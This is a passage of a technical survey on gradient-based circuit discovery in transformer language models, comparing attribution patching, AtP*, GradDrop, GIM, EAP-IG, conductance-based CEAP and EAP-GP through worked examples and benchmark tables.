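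Kramár and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Their published comparison of rankings is for the largest model, on one pair of prompts. The correct completion is "Spain" for the clean prompt, which names Barcelona, and "China" for the corrupted one, which names Beijing. They describe many pronounced false negatives, especially among the queries and keys, but give no count or percentage. Many of these components also changed some attention weight substantially when patched, as expected under saturation.

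How much a circuit loses in this way depends on how much of the behaviour requires changes in attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the full residual stream from one prompt to another at 18,221 combinations of layer and text region, across six models with up to a billion parameters. Holding all later attention weights at their unpatched values preserved 90 percent of the summed effect, so most of it didn't require those weights to change. But this total is weak evidence about any single query or key, and a circuit that omits the relevant queries and keys can't explain why a head attends where it does.

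### Recomputing the softmax

To handle saturated attention, Kramár and colleagues propose calculating the softmax exactly and using the linear approximation only for the rest of the network.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the head's query.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the keys and the attention weights $w$. A backward pass gives the slopes $g$ of the metric with respect to those weights.
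3. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, to get the weights $w'$ that the patched head would have.
4. Score the query as $(w' - w)\cdot g$.

In the two-key example, step 3 gives the correct weight of 0.047, so the score is exact if the metric responds linearly to the attention weight.

Keys take more work, because one key affects the attention of every later position. Recomputing all the weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. The formula for a single changed score avoids this. Since the other weights keep their proportions, the new weight $w'_t$ of the patched key is enough to determine the whole effect at one query position:

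$$\frac{w'_t - w_t}{1 - w_t}\Big(g_t - \sum_k w_k g_k\Big).$$

Summing this over the query positions gives the key's score. The sum takes time proportional to the square of the sequence length, as ordinary attention does. Correcting the scores of all queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

On the Barcelona prompt, the repair removed most of the false negatives that Kramár and colleagues could remove with any method. It also helped on 120 IOI pairs. They measured this by counting the forward passes a researcher would need to find the most important components by working down the ranking and checking each one with exact patching. The repaired method looked notably worse on IOI when they measured effects by denoising, and they have no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

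The repair corrects only the softmax that a query or key feeds directly. A head's output may matter because it changes the query of a later, saturated head. The gradient used to score that output still passes through the later head's flat softmax, so the score can still be close to zero.

Scoring edges instead of nodes solves part of this problem, since the edge into the later head's query can have its own softmax calculation. But each sending component changes the query or key differently, so the calculation must be repeated for each one. According to the compute formula from Kramár and colleagues, this increases the multiplications for edges into queries and keys by a factor of 8 for a 15-token prompt in GPT-2 Small, and by about 107 for a 1,024-token prompt. They propose a similar repair for edges into MLPs, whose neurons can also saturate. It uses the linear approximation up to the neuron's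 input and then applies the neuron's activation function exactly. They calculate how much compute these edge methods need but report no tests of their accuracy.

### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found a second kind of false negative that doesn't require a flat region. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later components do. If these two effects have opposite signs and similar sizes, a small error in estimating either one can be large compared with their sum.

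Suppose the direct effect is $-2.0$ and the indirect effect is $+1.8$, for a total of $-0.2$. If the linear approximation overestimates the indirect effect by 10 percent, it gives $+1.98$, and the estimated total is $-0.02$, one tenth of the true value.

Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which removes every route that passes through that layer. If $\hat\Delta_\ell$ is a component's score with layer $\ell$ removed, its new score is

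$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat\Delta_\ell\big|.$$

The divisor is $L - 1$ because removing the component's own layer always gives zero. In the example, suppose the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer of a 36-layer model, the depth of Pythia-12B. Removing that layer gives a score of size 2.0, and removing any of the 34 other layers still gives 0.02. The new score is $2.68/35$, or about 0.077, which is almost four times the old score but still well below the exact value of 0.2. GradDrop is meant to move such components up the ranking so that exact patching can check them, not to estimate the size of their effects.

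The evidence that cancellation caused these errors is mixed. Kramár and colleagues examined the three largest false negatives that GradDrop corrected among Pythia-12B's neurons. In two, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop also takes a lot of compute, since it adds $L$ backward passes, or about half that with some reuse of intermediate results. Cancellation varies from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces it. For a set of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend the softmax repair alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. They recommend combining both repairs, as AtP\*, only for single prompt pairs. They also leave GradDrop out of their proposed method for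 edges, where separate edges can reveal the opposing routes.

Both repairs can still miss important components, but random patching can bound how large a missed effect might be. Each run patches a random 1 or 3 percent of the components at once. For each component, Kramár and colleagues compare the average effect of the runs that included it with the average of those that didn't, then use a statistical test to derive an upper bound on any missed effect. This needs far fewer runs than patching every component individually, but it assumes that effects roughly add up when several components are patched together.

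### Redundant tokens within one head

Exact patching can also miss the importance of an attention score. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with the same value vector and ignores a third. If a patch removes the attention to one of the two, the softmax shifts that attention to the other, and the head's output stays the same. The output changes only if the patch removes both. Edin, Christensen and colleagues call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). It resembles the effect of backup heads in the IOI circuit, but here the backup is another token within the same head.

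The gradient is zero here too, although neither weight is saturated. Both are 0.5, where the slope of a weight with respect to its own score is steepest. The gradient vanishes because each of the two tokens contributes exactly the weighted average, which makes the bracket in the formula for $\partial M/\partial s_j$ zero. Recomputing the softmax exactly, as AtP\* does, also gives zero, which is the correct answer for a patch to one token.

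To find out how often this happens, Edin and colleagues looked at the most influential 1 percent of attention weights. They counted a case whenever at least two tokens had a weight above 0.01 and all such tokens contributed nearly equally to the output. Every input had some cases, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 across models and datasets. These counts depend on the thresholds, which they chose only to obtain a set of examples. In those examples, removing the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

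### How GIM changes the backward pass

Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), keeps the EAP formula but alters the backward pass in three places.

GIM first changes the softmax. It divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and uses the resulting, more even weights to calculate the gradient. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 4 and 0. The first two each contribute 1 to the metric per unit of attention, and the third contributes nothing. The table compares two gradient estimates with the effect of lowering one or both of the high scores by 10.

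| Calculation | One score lowered | Both scores lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | −0.009 | −0.986 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.045 | −0.090 |
| Gradient at temperature 2 | −0.297 | −0.594 |

(If the backward pass also divides the gradient by the temperature, the values in the last row halve.) The higher temperature brings the estimate closer to the joint effect but further from the effect of a single patch. It also helps with ordinary saturation. In the two-key example, the estimated fall in attention grows from 0.009 to 0.28, while the exact fall is 0.95.

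GIM's second change is to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a component uses it. If a patch removes one contribution, the total shrinks and the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, which hides part of the loss. GIM therefore treats the scale as a constant during the backward pass. Kramár and colleagues had analysed the same change in a toy model and concluded that it would generally not help when patches are small compared with the residual stream, as was the case for nearly all the components they studied. But they judged it against the exact effect of one patch, which includes the rescaling that GIM deliberately leaves out.

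GIM's third alteration halves the gradient wherever a head multiplies queries by keys, because an earlier component may affect both. Edin and colleagues give an example with $X = 3$, a query of $4X$ and a key of $5X$. The product is 180, so setting $X$ to zero reduces it by 180, but the gradient estim**of that reduction** is 360. Halving the gradient gives the correct 180, but only because the corrupted value is zero. If $X$ falls from 3 to 2 instead, the product falls by 100, while the ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved estimate is 60. Edin and colleagues also point out that a component may affect the query much more than the key, and they call the correction an oversimplification.

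### What GIM estimates

On the MIB benchmark, GIM had the highest average area under the faithfulness curve among the methods with results for every task and model. The table shows that average over 11 task-model combinations, along with the three combinations with exact edge patching results.

| Method | Average | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
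| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |
| Exact edge patching | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |

Areas above 1 come mainly from circuits that omit components working against the right answer. On the measure that rewards matching the full model, where lower is better, GIM and EAP-IG both average 0.07 and plain EAP averages 0.08. Edin and colleagues object that this second measure penalises a method for correctly finding components with negative effects. Even so, the results support only the narrower claim that GIM is better at separating helpful edges from harmful ones. Its circuits don't match the full model more closely than those of EAP-IG.

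The softmax change also seems to contribute least to GIM's performance. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn and tested the resulting scores for input tokens. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when they erase the highest-scoring tokens, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures the same for the lowest-scoring tokens, so lower is better. Averaging their results over six datasets and five models gives the following.

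| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without the constant layer-norm scale | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without the halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Removing the softmax change even improved comprehensiveness in 9 of the 30 cases. The three changes reinforce one another, and their value could differ for circuits, where Edin and colleagues didn't repeat the test because it would take too much computation. But the results give little reason to think that redundant tokens within a head are the main thing ordinary gradients miss.

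Unlike activation patching, GIM is also meant to estimate the effect of changing several interacting attention scores together. Its score for a single head can therefore be far from the exact patching result and still be a reasonable estimate of the joint effect. Edin and colleagues say the right choice depends on whether the change of interest would affect all the interacting scores. GIM is based on the assumption that it always would, which they acknowledge can fail.

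The joint effect is arguably the better one to measure when building circuits, because a faithfulness test corrupts all the edges outside the circuit at once. The comparison with exact edge patching fits this view. On both Qwen-2.5 tasks, GIM scored well above exact patching and matched the full model more closely, with distances of 0.02 and 0.10 compared with 0.49 and 0.36. If GIM's only advantage were a better approximation of single patches, its scores would probably approach those of exact patching rather than exceed them by this much.

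## Averaging gradients between two inputs: EAP-IG

The softmax repair and GIM change how gradients pass through parts of the network. EAP-IG leaves the backward pass unchanged but runs it at several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Hanna and colleagues designed it to find edges that plain EAP misses because the loss is flat at the clean activation.

### The procedure

EAP-IG uses blends of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. One such blend is the vector halfway between the embeddings of "John" and "Sally", which exists even though no word lies halfway between the two names. Below, $e$ and $e'$ are the embeddings of the whole clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the number of steps.

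1. Run the model on both prompts and store every node's output, $a_u$ and $a'_u$.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, run the model on the blend $e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')$ and compute the metric's gradient at every receiving input.
3. Average the $m$ gradients at each receiving input, and multiply the average by the activation difference.

The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is therefore

$$\hat\Delta^{\mathrm{IG}}_{u\to v} = (a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\Big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\Big).$$

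The IOI prompts differ in one token. With five steps, the embedding at that position is 20, 40, 60, 80 and then 100 percent "John", and the rest is "Sally". The other embeddings stay the same, but activations at that position and later positions can change throughout the model.

The last sample is the clean prompt, so EAP-IG with one step is plain EAP. This isn't true of some implementations, such as that of Wu and colleagues, which starts at the corrupted prompt and stops one step short of the clean one, so a single step would use only the gradient at the corrupted prompt. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also notes that one step of EAP-IG in the *MIB* benchmark differs from EAP.

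EAP-IG computes $m$ gradients where EAP computes one, and Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. If the metric is KL divergence, the sample at the clean prompt contributes nothing, so the score comes entirely from the other four.

### Blending activations, or using only the endpoints

Marks and colleagues proposed a similar method at about the same time, but blend activations instead of embeddings. They run the clean prompt and set a node's output to values between its corrupted and clean ones, following the path that a patch to that node would take. With enough steps, the scores of all the edges leaving the node add up to the exact effect of patching it. EAP-IG doesn't guarantee this, because blending the embeddings changes the activations of many other nodes at the same time.

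Blending activations takes more compute because nodes in different layers can't share a run. Changing an early node's output also changes what later nodes receive, so the method works through the model one sublayer at a time. *MIB* reports that the compute required is proportional to the number of steps times the number of layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 attention sublayers and 12 MLPs, plus the input embeddings, so five steps would take 125 runs instead of 5. AutoCircuit, a circuit-finding library by Miller and colleagues, has a faster version that blends every node's output in the same run, although the blended outputs then interfere with each other.

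The simplest alternative averages only the gradients at the two endpoints:

$$(a'_u - a_u)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla_v M(e) + \nabla_v M(e')\big).$$

Hanna and colleagues compared all of these on six tasks. Their version produced circuits about as faithful as those from the slower activation method, and more faithful than AutoCircuit's on every task except IOI. It beat the endpoint average only on subject–verb agreement.

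Two-step EAP-IG did worse than the endpoint average, although both use the clean gradient and one other. Two-step EAP-IG takes the other gradient from halfway along the path, while the endpoint average takes it from the corrupted prompt. Much of the improvement over EAP may therefore come from using any gradient far from the clean run, with the intermediate points adding little on these tasks. The endpoint average would still fail on an attention weight that moves from near zero to near one, since the softmax is flat at both ends.

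### Faithfulness by task and circuit size

The main experiments use GPT-2 Small. Hanna and colleagues built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges with their greedy search, and tried up to 2,000 edges when none of those circuits was faithful. They used 190 to 2,000 prompt pairs per task. The metric is the logit difference for IOI, gender bias and capital–country, and the difference in total probability between right and wrong answers for the other three tasks.

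| Task | Clean prompt and expected answer | Faithfulness of EAP and EAP-IG | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went…", Mary | Both level off at 0.6 | Soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that", she | Both pass 0.8 | Better up to 500 edges |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", 42 or more | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher in small circuits | No clear advantage |
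| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of", Albania | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher at all sizes | No clear advantage |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet", are | EAP completely unfaithful until 1,000 edges; EAP-IG far better | Far better than EAP |
| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other", gems | EAP about 0.5 at 2,000 edges; EAP-IG with KL about 1 | Below EAP-IG with KL |

With its usual metric, EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. But on IOI with logit difference as the metric, exact patching did much better than either method, so averaging left much of the approximation error on that task uncorrected.

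EAP's largest failure was on subject–verb agreement. It selected many heads that had no incoming edges, and pruning them left nothing of its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits. Of 1,000 selected edges, 807 survived, compared with 916 for EAP-IG. EAP also left out the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for a faithful circuit on this task. All the other methods gave that edge a high score. Nanda had already found that attribution patching approximates the first MLP badly, so averaging could plausibly help here. But Hanna and colleagues don't report whether the gradient on this edge was close to zero, and a function that curves sharply without being flat could cause the same mistake.

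The high score on hypernymy, the task of naming the category a word belongs to, is harder to interpret. No exact-patching circuit reached full faithfulness on this task. Hanna and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG with KL may have done so by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

They repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B with 100 examples per task. EAP-IG was better wherever they could see a difference. The complete failure on subject–verb agreement did not recur, although they didn't test very small circuits in these models.

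EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer than EAP's to those from exact patching, as they should have been if EAP-IG worked simply by correcting underestimated effects. The differences between the two methods' total errors were also small compared with the errors themselves. The Pearson correlation with exact scores, which measures how close two sets of numbers are to a linear relationship, was above 0.8 for EAP-IG on every task and always lower for EAP. But EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the ranking from exact patching, and EAP-IG's agreed better only on roughly the top 50 edges.

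Most of the 32,491 edges hardly affect any given task, so their relative ranking matters little. Ranking a few essential edges correctly can matter more. That is good evidence for using EAP-IG to select circuits, but weak evidence that any particular score is accurate.

### Why overlap with hand-found circuits misled

An EAP circuit for IOI can contain 90 percent of the nodes found by hand and still have a faithfulness of zero. For greater-than, Hanna and colleagues measured the faithfulness of the smallest such circuit at only 0.51.

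Overlap counts every node or edge equally, but removing a single edge can disable much of a circuit. On subject–verb agreement, EAP overtook EAP-IG in overlap with the exact-patching circuit at around 250 edges. EAP's circuit was still much less faithful than EAP-IG's, probably because it lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.

An overlap test would also have missed much of the difference between the methods. On IOI, EAP and EAP-IG recovered the hand-found edges about equally well. The IOI reference circuit is incomplete, since Wang and colleagues traced attention heads and left the role of the MLPs unclear. On greater-than, where the hand-found circuit includes MLPs, EAP-IG recovered both nodes and edges better than EAP.

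Overlap between different tasks' circuits has the same weakness. Hanna and colleagues took a circuit with at least 85 percent faithfulness for each task and ran it on the other tasks. For the hypernymy and capital–country circuits, the Jaccard index of the nodes (the number in both circuits divided by the number in either) was 0.58. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital–country, but the capital–country circuit had only 0.2 on hypernymy. No symmetric measure of overlap can predict both numbers. Across all task pairs, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but faithfulness is easy to predict for pairs with almost no overlap or a great deal, and overlap was little help in predicting it for the pairs in between.

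### What five steps can miss

Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on IOI, greater-than and gender bias. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit for greater-than. More than two steps gave similar, high faithfulness, so they chose five to leave a margin for error.

This is far below the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Choosing a circuit may not require accurate scores, and a clean prompt may be closer to its corrupted version than an image is to the black baseline often used in computer vision. The three tasks in this test did not include subject–verb agreement or hypernymy, where EAP and EAP-IG differed most.

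Five steps can still give a very wrong score for one edge. Suppose an activation moves in a straight line from its corrupted value at $t = 0$ to its clean value at $t = 1$, and the metric is

$$M(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(t - 0.5)}}.$$

This is a sigmoid centred halfway along the path, and $s$ sets how steep it is. For both $s = 20$ and $s = 100$, the metric rises by almost exactly 1 over the path. With five steps, the samples are at $t = 0.2$, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. At $s = 20$, the gradients there are 0.049, 2.100, 2.100, 0.049 and 0.001, which average 0.86. At $s = 100$, the two largest gradients are only 0.0045 each, and the average is 0.002.

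The next table gives the estimated rise for different numbers of steps.

| Steps | $s = 20$ | $s = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0000 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 12.50 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.0000 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At $s = 20$, the sigmoid climbs from 0.05 to 0.95 over about 29 percent of the path, so if samples are spaced 20 percent apart, at least one lands within the climb. At $s = 100$, the same climb takes only 6 percent of the path and falls between two samples. With ten steps, one sample lands on the steepest point, and the estimate is 2.5 times the actual rise. Adding steps improves the estimate steadily only once the spacing is smaller than the width of the rise.

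Averaging over prompts may hide many of these errors. If the steep part falls at a different point for each prompt, some estimates are too low and others too high, so the errors partly cancel. This could help explain why five steps were enough for circuits scored over hundreds of prompts. Averaging doesn't help when a score comes from one prompt, or when an edge always responds at the same point on the path. Wu and colleagues use 200 steps, which makes a missed rise much less likely but takes 40 times as many gradient computations as five steps.

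### Activations that don't move in a straight line

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness because input features change at a constant rate along the path. Activations inside the network generally change unevenly. Even when the embeddings change steadily, a neuron's activation may stay constant for most of the path and then change all at once.

To account for this, let $\alpha$ run from 0 at the corrupted prompt to 1 at the clean one, and write $a_u(\alpha)$ for the activation at each point. The change that passes through the edge is the gradient times the activation's rate of movement, added up along the path:

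$$\mathrm{Cond}_{u\to v} = \int_0^1 \nabla_v M(\alpha)\cdot\frac{da_u}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

This quantity is called conductance. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan introduced it for neurons in *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018). EAP-IG averages the gradient first and then multiplies by the total movement:

$$\Big(\int_0^1 \nabla_v M(\alpha)\,d\alpha\Big)\cdot\big(a_u(1) - a_u(0)\big).$$

(Both expressions measure the change from corrupted to clean, so their signs are the reverse of the noising scores above. Circuit selection uses absolute values, so this makes no difference.)

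The two agree if the activation moves at a constant rate or the gradient stays the same. Otherwise they differ by the covariance between the gradient and the rate of movement along the path. EAP-IG gives an activation too much credit if it moves mostly where the metric is flat, and too little if it moves mostly where the metric is steep. Adding steps doesn't remove this error, because it is present in the exact integrals.

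For a finite number of steps $K$, let $a^k$ and $g^k$ be the activation and the gradient after $k$ of the $K$ steps from the corrupted prompt. Wu and colleagues set the two sums side by side:

$$\text{EAP-IG: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\cdot\frac{a^K - a^0}{K}, \qquad \text{conductance: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\cdot\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big).$$

EAP-IG weights all gradients equally, while conductance weights each gradient by how much the activation changes during that step between the two inputs. Both methods need the same model runs, because each run that produces a gradient also produces the activations.

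The original definition of conductance seems to require more computation because it uses the derivative of each neuron with respect to every input. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018), Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje show that conductance equals integrated gradients applied to the neurons along the curved path they follow, so the individual derivatives are unnecessary.

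Conductance also restores completeness. In a simple network, the conductances of the neurons in any hidden layer add up to the change in the output. In a transformer, information can skip layers through the residual stream, so the sum must cover edges that together carry everything that reaches the output. Wu and colleagues note that the conductances of any set of edges that is necessary and sufficient to produce the output add up to the full change in the metric.

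*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, also states that EAP-IG satisfies completeness. For EAP-IG with blended embeddings, this is true of the edges that leave the input embeddings, because those activations move in a straight line. It isn't true in general for deeper edges.

### Keeping additive branches in order

Circuit selection depends on the order of the edges' scores, so an error that affected every edge equally would not change the circuit. Wu and colleagues prove that EAP-IG's error can reverse this order, even for a very simple function.

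The example has two branches, with activations $y_1$ and $y_2$, whose contributions add up to the output. The input moves from corrupted to clean in three equal stages.

| Stage | Rise in $y_1$ | Slope of output in $y_1$ | Rise in $y_2$ | Slope of output in $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

The contribution of $y_1$ rises by $1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3$, and that of $y_2$ rises by 1. The branches don't interact, so these increases equal the sizes of the exact patching effects, and $y_2$ matters more.

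Conductance multiplies the rise by the slope in each stage and adds the results, which gives $2/3$ and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total rise by the average slope. For $y_1$ this is $5/3 \times 2/3 = 10/9$, and for $y_2$ it is $3 \times 1/3 = 1$. EAP-IG therefore ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$. Most of the movement in $y_1$ happens during the flat stage, where it has no effect on the output, but EAP-IG credits that movement at the average slope. (The published proof gives the scores as $10/3$ and 3, because it omits a factor of $1/3$ from each. The reversal is the same.)

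By the theorem, one branch has a larger absolute conductance score than another if and only if patching it changes the output more, for every function that is a sum of separate branches. The proof uses the fact that conductance integrates the gradient of a branch's contribution along the path that the branch takes. This integral depends only on the endpoints, so it equals the change in the branch's contribution, which is also what patching the branch would remove.

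Wu and colleagues consider this case relevant because a transformer's residual stream is a sum. But later components combine its terms nonlinearly, and the theorem doesn't cover those interactions. Wu and colleagues argue that any such combination can be approximated to first order by a sum. This approximation is reasonable when a patch changes the combined quantities only slightly, but corrupted prompts can change them a lot.

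Suppose the metric is the product of two activations that rise together from 0 to 1. Patching either one back to 0 lowers the metric by 1. Conductance gives each activation a score of $1/2$, because the two scores must add up to the metric's total rise of 1, and EAP-IG gives the same scores. So conductance can correct the weights along the path and still not match an exact patch. Conductance also needs enough steps. In the sigmoid example, the activation moves at a constant rate, so conductance with five steps misses the steep rise, as EAP-IG does.

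Wu and colleagues introduce CEAP, a version of EAP that uses conductance scores. Its clearest advantage over EAP-IG is that the circuits it selects change less when the prompts are resampled. It did not consistently improve faithfulness. On GPT-2 XL, CEAP found smaller faithful circuits for nearly all the subject–verb agreement templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. Their explanation is that both methods score edges along a path on which the whole model moves from corrupted to clean. A faithfulness test holds the excluded edges at their corrupted values, so the remaining activations follow a different path. The error from this mismatch could easily be larger than the difference between the two methods' scores.

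### Why researchers still choose EAP-IG

Several 2026 papers, including *Beyond Patching* and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, still present EAP-IG as the remedy for flat gradients.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, use EAP-IG to find the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that make them report too much confidence in wrong answers. They too choose it because of saturation, and they use five steps. Circuits of 2,000 to 3,000 edges, out of more than 500,000, recovered at least 70 percent of the behaviour.

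Their checks on single components agreed less well with the scores. In the Llama model, several early MLPs were among the ten highest-scoring components, but patching them individually had no effect. Zhao and colleagues interpret these MLPs as relays that pass the signal on without driving the behaviour. However, they patched only the last token position, while the prompts differ earlier, where the model's answer appears, so they may have missed what those MLPs do at other positions.

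The same group applies five-step EAP-IG to editing facts in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), again to reduce saturation. They keep the highest-scoring edges (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) as the circuit and update only the weights of its components. If the five samples miss an edge, the edit could therefore leave out a relevant component.

A better gradient may not be enough when edges or features work together. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on an online forum, also introduces integrated gradients to deal with zero gradients. It compares the activation version with a trained mask that chooses all the features in a circuit together. The features come from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. On Gemma 9B, a Google model, the mask gave more faithful circuits with fewer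 features on every task tested. On one task, looking up a key in a Python dictionary, integrated gradients recovered less than half of the model's performance. The comparison is biased towards the mask, because it was trained to match the model's logit difference, which is also used to measure faithfulness.

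## Flat stretches on the path itself: EAP-GP

The points that EAP-IG samples between the corrupted and clean prompts can fall where the function is flat. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2025) tracks the gradient for one edge in GPT-2 Small along EAP-IG's straight path on the IOI task. The gradient is close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path and varies only in between, so three of EAP-IG's five samples, at 20, 80 and 100 percent of the way, are on a flat stretch or at the edge of one.

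Zhang and colleagues attribute the flat stretches to the straight-line path, which stays the same however the model behaves along it. They propose EAP-GP, which uses the model's own gradients to choose the path. In most of their tests, EAP-GP finds more faithful circuits than EAP-IG. It is less clear that avoiding flat stretches is the reason, because a flat stretch often does no harm.

### A path that follows the model's output

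Zhang and colleagues define a saturation region as a segment of the path where the gradient of the loss at the edge's receiving input stays close to zero. They say saturation effects occur when an edge's score accumulates over such segments and so responds little to changes in the activation.

EAP-GP avoids these regions by choosing each point on the path based on how the model behaves at the previous one. Let $G(\gamma)$ be the model's output when the activation is $\gamma$.

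1. Start at the clean activation, $\gamma_0 = a$.
2. Run the model and compute the squared distance between its output and the corrupted run's output, $D(\gamma) = \|G(\gamma) - G(a')\|^2$.
3. Find the gradient of $D$ with a backward pass, divide it by its own length, and step in the opposite direction:

$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{\nabla D(\gamma_j)}{\|\nabla D(\gamma_j)\|}.$$

4. Repeat until there are $k$ new points. Zhang and colleagues use $k = 5$.
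5. Average the metric's gradient over those points and multiply by the activation difference:

$$\hat\Delta^{\mathrm{GP}}_{u\to v} = (a_u - a'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_v M(\gamma_j).$$

Each step moves in the direction that brings the output towards the corrupted output fastest. Zhang and colleagues argue that the path therefore stays where the model is responsive. They call this path GradPath, a name that *IG2* (2024) had already used for a gradient-based path between inputs.

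The equations describe a separate path for each edge's activation. GPT-2 Small has 157 sending nodes, and building a path for each would take far longer than the run times Zhang and colleagues report, so all the edges probably share one path. *CircuitKIT* implements the method this way, with a single path that starts at the clean embeddings.

### When a flat stretch causes errors

A stretch of the path with zero gradient correctly adds nothing to the integral. For example, an edge's gradient might be zero over the first and last fifths of the path and rise and fall smoothly in between, following $\sin^2(\pi(t - 0.2)/0.6)$. Its true average over the path is 0.3. EAP-IG's five samples are 0, 0.75, 0.75, 0 and 0, which also average 0.3, so the three zero samples cause no error in this case.

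Flat samples can't change the ranking either if the gradient is near zero for every edge at the same points, because they only divide all the scores by the same number. Near-zero gradients cause trouble when the remaining samples miss a steep part of the path, as five steps did for the steeper sigmoid, or when edges are flat in different places and the samples suit some edges better than others.

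A different kind of flat stretch can distort even an exact integral. The output stays constant because large gradients for separate activations cancel. Suppose two activations both rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the input moves from corrupted to clean. The metric's gradients are $(1, 1)$ in the first half of the path and $(5, -5)$ in the second.

| Part of the path | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Change in metric |
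|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second half | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients score | 3.0 | −2.0 | 1 |

The metric rises only in the first half of the path, where the two activations contribute equally. The second half leaves the metric unchanged but changes the two equal scores to 3 and −2. Completeness still holds because the scores add up to 1. Taking more samples gives the same result.

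These scores may or may not be wrong. The gradients in the table fit the function

$$M = \min(x_1 + x_2,\ 1) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

With this function, patching activation 1 from 1 to 0 lowers the metric by 2.5 and patching activation 2 raises it by 2.5, so the scores of 3 and −2 are roughly right. The IOI circuit contains this kind of opposition, between heads that promote the correct name and heads that suppress it. But the gradients along the straight path would be the same if the last two terms were steep near the path but could never move the metric by more than 0.1. Patching either activation would then change the metric by at most 0.1, and the same scores would be badly wrong.

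### Evidence from image classifiers

The argument about cancelling gradients comes from work on pixels. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) split each image's path at the point where the output had completed 90 percent of its rise. The results were averaged over 2,500 images for each of three classifiers, with 200 steps per path, so the findings can't be explained by too few samples.

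In Inception-v3, the output reached the 90 percent mark after only 28 percent of the path. By completeness, the pixel scores from the remaining 72 percent add up to just a tenth of the total rise. Yet the vector of those scores was on average 2.5 times as long as the vector from the first part. The full scores also resembled the flat part more closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for the part where the output rose. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

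Miglani and colleagues then tested whether the flat part made the scores worse. They erased pixels in order of score, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking.

| Classifier | Rising part only | Flat part only | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.157 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.088 | 0.146 |
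| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.081 | 0.128 |

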